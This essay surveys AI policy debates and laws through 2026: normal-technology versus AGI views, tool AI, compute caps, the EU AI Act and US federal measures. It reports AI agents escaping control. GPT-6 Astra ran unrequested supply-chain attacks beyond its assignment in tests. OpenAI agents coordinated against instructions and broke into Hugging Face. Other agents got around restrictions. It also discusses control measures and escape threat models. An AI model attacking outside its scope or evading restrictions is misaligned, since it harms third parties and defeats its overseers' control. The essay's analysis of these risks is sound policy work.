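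OpenAI's talk of "the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra fits this account, because it gave governments no obvious reason to do anything. But OpenAI had also announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. So a company can act on a threshold tied to one kind of harm before that harm occurs, even though "AGI" is too vague to act on.

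### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do, while power is its ability to change the world. People fear that AI systems will become more capable, use their capabilities to gain power and then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that this is possible, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making sure that even a very powerful system acts as people intend.

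Many ways of withholding power from an AI system come from ordinary engineering. An operator can give the system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, audit it regularly and install circuit breakers that stop it when something unusual happens. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would start approving actions without checking them, or the firm using the system would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

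Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to want this control, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving companies, Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence to operate and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social harms are harder to trace to a social media recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car, and both markets and regulators did much less about them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some AI products will cause harms that are easy to trace and others will cause harms that are hard to trace, so the market can't be the only safeguard.

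Their confidence in control also depends on a prediction about how far machines can surpass people. They think many important tasks involve so much chance that skilled people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. They therefore predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

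### Resilience or restriction

Resilience means preparing before a shock so that it does less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that they think would help however AI develops, including protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, more technical expertise in government and better defences for critical systems. They would also promote competition, divide oversight among several regulators and encourage open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They admit that these last three policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

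"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so the paper predicts that governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to enforce the limits. If a few approved models served everyone, a flaw in one would also expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper favours putting most defences closer to where harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a customer advertising shoes from one stealing passwords, but an email filter can detect suspicious patterns in incoming messages.

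The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI was normal at all. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute. They pointed out that their argument about slow diffusion had never covered misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Whether misuse does serious damage depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology.

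Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic about cybersecurity. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders came to rely on these programs because defenders have better access to their own systems and a reason to find the flaws first. But for a time teenagers could bring down leading websites, and AI may put schools, hospitals and power grids through a similar period. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that limiting access to the most advanced models might help, but they think it could do so for at most a few months because open-weight models are not far behind.

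A few months could matter a great deal to a hospital that has to repair its software, but only if somebody pays for the repairs, and governments have a poor record of doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at these. They suspect that restrictions appeal to officials partly because the executive branch can act alone to impose them on a few companies. They consider a restriction extraordinary, and think it needs stronger justification, if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. As a warning, they cite the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

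### The case that AI is abnormal

In the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), first disputes their evidence of slow adoption. It cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Doctors were consulting chatbots without asking permission while their hospitals still struggled to buy a good sepsis program. The two studies' figures count users rather than hours of use, the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out, but they do show how easily people can start using a general assistant without their institution's approval.

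The AI Futures Project also thinks average adoption is the wrong thing to measure. In its scenario, the important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can apply them directly to building the next ones, so slow adoption by dentists and shipping firms would not delay that work. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay.

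The two sides disagree about what limits learning. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the long development of self-driving cars as evidence that the real world slows AI down. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. The AI Futures Project infers that self-driving cars took so long because current systems need far more data than people do, and it sees no reason why that should always be true. It also sees no reason why the best human forecasters should be the best possible. Philip Tetlock's research identified "superforecasters" who beat earlier experts, and later methods for combining forecasts did better than individuals, so someone who had declared a limit in 1980 would have been wrong. These arguments make a limit at the human level look arbitrary, but they don't show how far above it machines can go.

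Even a small chance of catastrophe might justify precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project compares this view to that of some commentators in February and March 2020, who thought it premature to prepare for a global pandemic because forecasts of one rested on unproven assumptions. It adds that the harms Narayanan and Kapoor do take seriously, such as a loss of social trust, are speculative too. On resilience, it doubts that governments can respond more quickly when powerful AI is more widely available. For example, officials trying to cut off money to a terrorist group would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

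### What the two sides agreed on

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which the two essays' main authors wrote together, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Its authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until then, but that it will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system could not come out of a laboratory and would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit the pace. The three AI Futures authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which they thought strong AGI was as likely as not to arrive.

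They also agreed on many policies. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. All five also thought that rapid, secret AI progress inside a company would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. A minister could adopt all these policies without deciding who is right about the 2030s, but they don't settle whether to allow the next powerful open-weight model or require a licence for the next large training run.

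### Evidence from 2026

Ordinary firms have adopted AI at about the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

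AI companies are moving much faster, as the AI Futures Project predicted. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure may be too high. Even if the true figure is half as large, the change was much faster than the spread of electric motors.

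In cybersecurity, models became both more capable and more likely to misuse that capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so it can reach victims who never dealt with the attacker.

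The July incident is harder to fit into the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that risks come mostly from deploying AI, not developing it, and that a badly behaved system would fail tests in less important settings before anyone trusted it in more important ones. But the OpenAI agents that coordinated against their instructions were still being evaluated when they broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Better barriers, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented the break-in, but their account of how society learns safely assumes that tests are contained.

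OpenAI's pauses are consistent with both views. The company paused training in September after its agents had again got around restrictions. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that it also shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A supporter of the normal-technology view can say that OpenAI held back an unreliable product, as a car maker might. A critic can reply that car makers don't have to stop design work over the risk that a prototype will escape their control.

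The prediction about persuasion has survived only in its narrowest form. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations were a weak test, because people often give to charity willingly. No comparable result shows AI talking people into seriously harming themselves, and researchers could hardly run that experiment. According to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents may come close for programmers, but it is less clear that anyone can yet trust an agent with their travel, taxes and appointments.

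### Tool AI, from Karnofsky to Aguirre

The idea of keeping AI as a tool has a longer history in debates about AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in 2012 to criticise the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligent agents. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would produce the most of some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, finds a fast route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Karnofsky asked why developers should not build very advanced AI in the same way.

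Karnofsky's tool could have any degree of intelligence and generality, provided that it did not act. Aguirre instead considers AI highly risky when it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. His tool AI may have one or two of these properties. In November 2023 he called for closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human AI that is both autonomous and general, and he expanded the argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

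| System | Autonomous | General | Highly intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AGI, in Aguirre's sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combination matters because each property removes a limit on the others. A driverless car can kill someone, but it can't raise money or write software. GPT-4 could answer some questions about both, but only when prompted. A system with all three properties could do a person's work from start to finish, but it could also pursue a bad plan in many fields unprompted. Drexler would similarly avoid open-ended agents by giving AI services bounded tasks, but he relied mainly on developers' own interests, whereas Aguirre wants laws.

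### Counting and capping computing power

*Keep the Future Human* proposes that governments track computing power, cap it, make developers legally responsible for harm and set safety standards that become stricter with the danger. The tracking would cover both training and running models, using a standard method that outsiders could verify. For training a language model, a common rule of thumb is

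C ≈ 6 × N × T

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters in the model and T is the number of words or word-pieces in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word-pieces would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An inspector could compare this with what the developer's chips could have done in the time. For a model in use, the relevant measure is operations per second, because more computing power lets a model think faster or run in more copies.

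The cap would prohibit systems that exceed a fixed amount of computing power, and Aguirre wants both law and hardware to enforce it. Chips could, for example, be designed not to work together in larger groups than their owner's permit allows. His plan relies on a few manufacturers making nearly all the specialised chips. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, say that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. Both have a point, because chips are a bottleneck for training the largest model this year but a much weaker one for copying it later. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a system at the limit today would need only an eighth as much in three years. The government would have to keep lowering the cap and inspect a growing number of ordinary computers.

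A cap is also a crude way to limit danger. A huge model that only predicts the weather might exceed it, while a smaller agent that breaks into computers would not. The other two measures, strict liability and safety standards, are meant to deal with this. Strict liability would make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. The safety standards would place few requirements on weak or narrow systems, but developers of the most dangerous ones would need approval in advance, which amounts to a licence.

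Aguirre doesn't think this would ruin the AI industry. Companies would still need many chips, and he expects them to invest in making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised. He believes these could provide almost everything people want from AI. That may be right for drug discovery or translation, but it is doubtful for customers who now pay for an agent because it does a whole job without them.

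### A prohibition and a scientist that doesn't act

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement is much narrower than Aguirre's programme, because it would allow AGI that was not superintelligent. It is also much less specific, and doesn't say how a regulator would recognise superintelligence in development, who would judge whether there was a consensus, or how states would enforce the ban on each other.

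Bengio has also proposed something to build instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors describe a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. It would keep several plausible theories in play and report how uncertain it was. One of its uses would be to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action a would cause harm:

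P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T), summed over all theories T

where D is the data and P(T | D) is how probable each theory is in light of it. Suppose that an agent asks to install an update, and that two theories explain what the update does. The first has a probability of 95 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. The second has a probability of 5 per cent and implies a 40 per cent chance. A checker that trusted only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent. The Scientist AI would estimate it at about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the less likely theory, and would block the update if the limit were 1 per cent.

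This use is more practical than a plan that needs everyone to stop building agents, because it assumes that other people will build them. But the checker must understand the world well enough to predict what a very capable agent's action would do, and it must make that prediction quickly. Someone could also turn the checker into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

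### Would agents drive out tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safer. His economic reason is that a tool has to wait for a person. A trading program that asks permission for each trade will lose money to one that doesn't, and a company that keeps a person in every decision has to pay that person. His technical reason is that agents should also become more intelligent. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which source to read and how long to think about a problem, so it learns more from the same resources than a system that only takes in the data people supply.

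The past few years have mostly supported him. Companies gave chatbots web search, then the ability to run code and operate computers, and each step made them more useful. AI that is general and intelligent but not autonomous, the category Aguirre favours, was the leading commercial product in 2023 and is now a component of agents. Unger and Narayanan's plan for agents that people can steer tries to make a person's involvement worth the time it takes, but the delay is still a disadvantage when customers are paying for speed.

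Aguirre answers that competition takes place under laws, which can make the agent the more expensive choice. In an invented example, an agent earns a company $10 million a year more than a tool but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. If victims must prove negligence and never can, the company chooses the agent. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year, so the tool is better by $10 million. But a company with only $500 million can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is $5 million a year and the agent is again more profitable. The law would therefore have to require insurance for the full $2 billion. No insurer could cover the end of civilisation, so Aguirre also needs the cap and the licences.

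Liability also applies only within a court's jurisdiction. If a rival country allowed agents, its companies and armed forces would have the advantages Gwern describes, and other governments would be under strong pressure to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor think countries have little reason to race each other in ordinary uses of AI, since accidents would mostly hurt their own people, but this reasoning doesn't apply to armies.

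### Where to draw the line now

In 2012 or even 2023, a law against highly autonomous general systems would have prohibited something that did not exist. Agents are now ordinary products. A regulator who applied Aguirre's three properties strictly would have to ban some that people already depend on. Under a looser reading, the regulator would permit everything up to some level of autonomy that nobody has yet defined.

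The level of autonomy is hard to define because it depends on how people use a model as well as on how developers train it. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by sending its answers back to it as new instructions. A rule that a person must approve each step would be easy to write but would encourage people to approve steps without checking them. Licensing particular combinations of abilities would be more practical. For example, a license could be required for a general model that can run code, reach outside computers and start copies of itself without a person's permission. Regulators could check for those abilities, though developers would have an incentive to design products that fell just short of the definition.

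### Whether anyone would see a threshold in time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover AI's problems one at a time, in use, and to have a chance to correct each one. They could accept much of Aguirre's case if they believed that AI would instead cross a threshold beyond which people could not regain control. Aguirre could accept much of theirs if he believed that the warnings would be clear and early enough. The joint essay admits that nobody has good measures for telling the two futures apart in advance, and its authors say they are working on some.

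The attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, suggests how much warning there might be. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. People noticed and contained the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the damage was limited. But OpenAI, one of the best-equipped developers in the world, took a week to trace the attack to its own computers, and the victim had noticed first. A week is soon enough for a break-in of that size, but it would be too late if the agents had been able to copy themselves onto other machines and keep running there.

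Some preparation would be worth paying for under either view. A government could start counting computing power and require developers to report break-outs within a day, without yet imposing a cap. If AI turned out to be normal, the government would have spent some money on inspectors. It can't put off the decision on open-weight models in the same way, because if it allows a release and later regrets it, it can't get the copies back. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course is therefore least useful for the policy on which they and Aguirre disagree most.

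## Which goals governments have written into law

The main AI laws neither adopt AGI as a goal nor forbid it. Most binding rules depend on what people use a system for, how general or powerful the underlying model is, or how large its developer is. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed, with one set of rules for uses such as hiring and another for general-purpose models. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises from companies. Since September 2026, it has called all AI "super intelligence" in its documents.

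### What "human-centric" does in the AI Act

The Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to the European Commission's *Article 1*, an official copy of the Act's opening article. Its other stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation. The Act doesn't define "human-centric", but one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes AI as a tool for people that should increase human well-being, which is close to Shneiderman's view. Recitals only help courts interpret the articles, however. No authority can fine a company merely because its AI isn't human-centric, so the phrase has practical effect only through the duties in the rest of the Act.

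The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, made "human-centred values" one of its AI principles in 2019. It later added human oversight as an example of the safeguards it wants. Governments that endorse the principles don't have to legislate, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect, because EU legislators adopted it with small changes.

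By contrast, an executive order in the Federal Register (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security. Neither statement specifies what developers should build.

### Uses and general-purpose models

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating, they added rules for general-purpose models. They reached a compromise in December 2023, which the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes. The rules for uses and the rules for general-purpose models resemble two views of AI risk that Oldenburg and colleagues found among researchers. Researchers who regard intelligence as a single capacity see superintelligence as the main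 danger, which is a reason to regulate the most capable models. Those who think it consists of many capacities see different dangers in different fields, which is a reason to regulate uses. The EU adopted both sets of rules because of when ChatGPT appeared, and probably not because legislators had a theory of intelligence.

The Act's "high-risk" uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and deciding on public benefits. A company selling a system for one of these uses will have to manage its risks, check its training data and keep technical records. Article 14 also requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This is the closest the Act comes to making human-centred design compulsory. However, Article 14 sets no minimum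 share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could have every required control and still be used by staff who approve nearly everything.

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one doesn't compare the model with people, so regulators don't have to decide which people to compare it with. Article 51 adds a stricter category for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters falls below the threshold if trained on 10 trillion word-pieces, and above it if trained on 20 trillion. Crossing this threshold only adds to developers' obligations, whereas Aguirre's proposed cap would forbid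 models above a certain size.

Developers can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, which makes the threshold convenient but imprecise. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the stricter category, and the Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to add a model below the threshold. These criteria include how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is, which tools it can use and how many customers it has. Learning new tasks is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and autonomy is central to OpenAI's definition of AGI. The Act can therefore cover much of what people mean by AGI without using the term.

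### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a software firm in Lyon builds a tool that ranks job applicants using an American developer's large model, and a public hospital in Ghent buys the tool.

1. The American developer has to document its model, give the Lyon firm the information it needs to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents.
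2. The Lyon firm will have the high-risk duties, because ranking applicants is a listed use. It will have to design the tool so that hospital staff can question and overrule a ranking.
3. The hospital will have to assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using it. As a public body, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts. The Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

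The two sets of rules deal with different harms. An applicant can't learn from a summary of the training data why the tool ranked her below a man with an unbroken career. Nothing the Lyon firm does to make its rankings fair will stop another customer from using the same model to break into computers.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most systems built on them, but if the American developer sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. If the tool claimed to read applicants' emotions from video interviews, the Act would already prohibit it, because the EU banned most emotion recognition at work in February 2025.

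The case is harder if the hospital buys no hiring tool and a clerk pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. Under Article 25, anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on its provider's duties. On a plain reading, the hospital would then have to supply the risk management and technical records that the Lyon firm would have prepared, for a system it can't inspect. Few clerks will know that they are creating these duties. Rules based on use work best when someone has designed and sold a system for that use, which will happen less often as general assistants and agents replace specialised software.

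### The timetable and the Commission's powers

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives most of the resulting dates.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and new rules that chatbots must identify themselves and deepfakes carry labels |
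| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The AI Office can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

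The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. It required more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data to supply one and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. In other requests, it asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security and outside evaluation. According to Uuk, by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

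The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil-society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. Unless someone can check those declarations, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only as reliable as they are.

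### Why the high-risk duties came later

Before the Omnibus, the duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both, but not the rules for general-purpose models. This could look like a change of framing, with the EU's interest shifting from uses to powerful models.

Practical causes explain the delay better. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and some countries had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, had been ready since July. That month, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause covering both sets of rules, but the EU delayed only the set it wasn't ready to apply. It also started the rules on chatbots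 and deepfakes in August 2026 and used the Omnibus itself to ban a particular use, which suggests it had not lost interest in regulating uses.

But the practical problems come partly from the framing. Rules based on use need guidance for employers, banks, schools and hospitals, and they need enforcers in 27 countries. Rules for general-purpose models apply to far fewer companies, and mainly one office enforces them. Regulating uses is therefore likely to take longer, and it gives more businesses a reason to lobby for delay. The Commission can already fine the American developer in the example over its model, but nobody can enforce the high-risk rules against the Lyon firm until December 2027.

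### California and Illinois

Rejected applicants in the EU have some protection in the meantime from discrimination law and from data-protection law, which restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. California took a similar approach in 2026 when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule is short and applies to any software, whether a dedicated dismissal tool or a chatbot. Its weak point is the word "alone", because a manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends is formally making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a comparable problem in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even if someone at the bank has the final say.

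Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, so its rule depends partly on company size. An earlier Californian law, SB 53 of 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with revenue of $50 million could train an equally powerful model and avoid the duties that apply only to large developers. Revenue is easy to check, and the exemption spares small firms the cost of compliance, but low revenue does not make a developer's model safer.

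### The White House Accord

Federal policy on frontier models is mostly voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

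The six AI companies that signed the accord with Trump agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. Each will have an internal team and an outside auditor to check that its controls work, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and the results may not be comparable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

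The companies made their promises more specific at a meeting on 3 December, agreeing to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The promises could also gain some legal effect indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. A victim of a rogue agent might then argue in court that a developer without an outside auditor had been negligent.

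### "Super intelligence" in American documents

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the order as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*), so agencies following the order would have to use the new term even for ordinary software such as spam filters.

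The order does not change any statute or impose duties on private companies, as Arnold & Porter explain. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which would matter if Congress adopted it, because many laws depend on the present definition of AI. On 28 November, Trump went further in a social media post, writing that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). The post is not a regulation, and Trump did not say in it who would have to use the term.

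### The US–China dialogue

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "Super Intelligence". But Xi spoke of "AI" at the White House that week, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's state news agency had also used "AI" in a headline a few days before the summit, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026).

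The governments sound more alike when they describe their goals. In the same remarks, Xi said that AI development should always be under human control. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Both statements are closer to the EU's goal of "human-centric" AI than to a plan for building or banning superintelligence.

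The incident channel may be more useful than the choice of name, but it depends on what each government learns from its own companies. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned the Chinese government until someone informed it of the attack.

### What triggers a duty

| Rule or agreement | What brings it into effect | Legal force |
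|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Use, such as ranking job applicants | Binding from December 2027 |
| California's ban on firing by AI alone | Use | State law |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Generality, with extra duties based on capability and computing power | Binding, with fines since August 2026 |
| Illinois's audits | Developer's size and work on frontier models | State law |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Voluntary |
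| OECD principles | A government's endorsement | Not binding |
| US–China incident channel | A serious incident | Political agreement |

None of these rules depends on anyone declaring that AGI has arrived. The term has mattered legally in a private contract, where Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Congress also used the term in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which directed the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. That provision assigns work to officials but places no requirements on developers.

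Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would give the term "superintelligence" legal force. Such a ban needs its own definition, because the one federal agencies now use is so broad that the ban would cover spam filters. A definition in the researchers' sense would have to let a regulator recognise a superintelligent system before it was finished.

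Three other bills avoid this difficulty by giving a regulator in the Commerce Department power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need a licence to release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in unintended ways. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into building them, possibly including the computing power that Aguirre wants to cap. It could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research, which is how several companies expect to reach superintelligence. This restriction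 would not require a legal definition of superintelligence.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is developing.

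## Whether the AGI goal crowds out other goals

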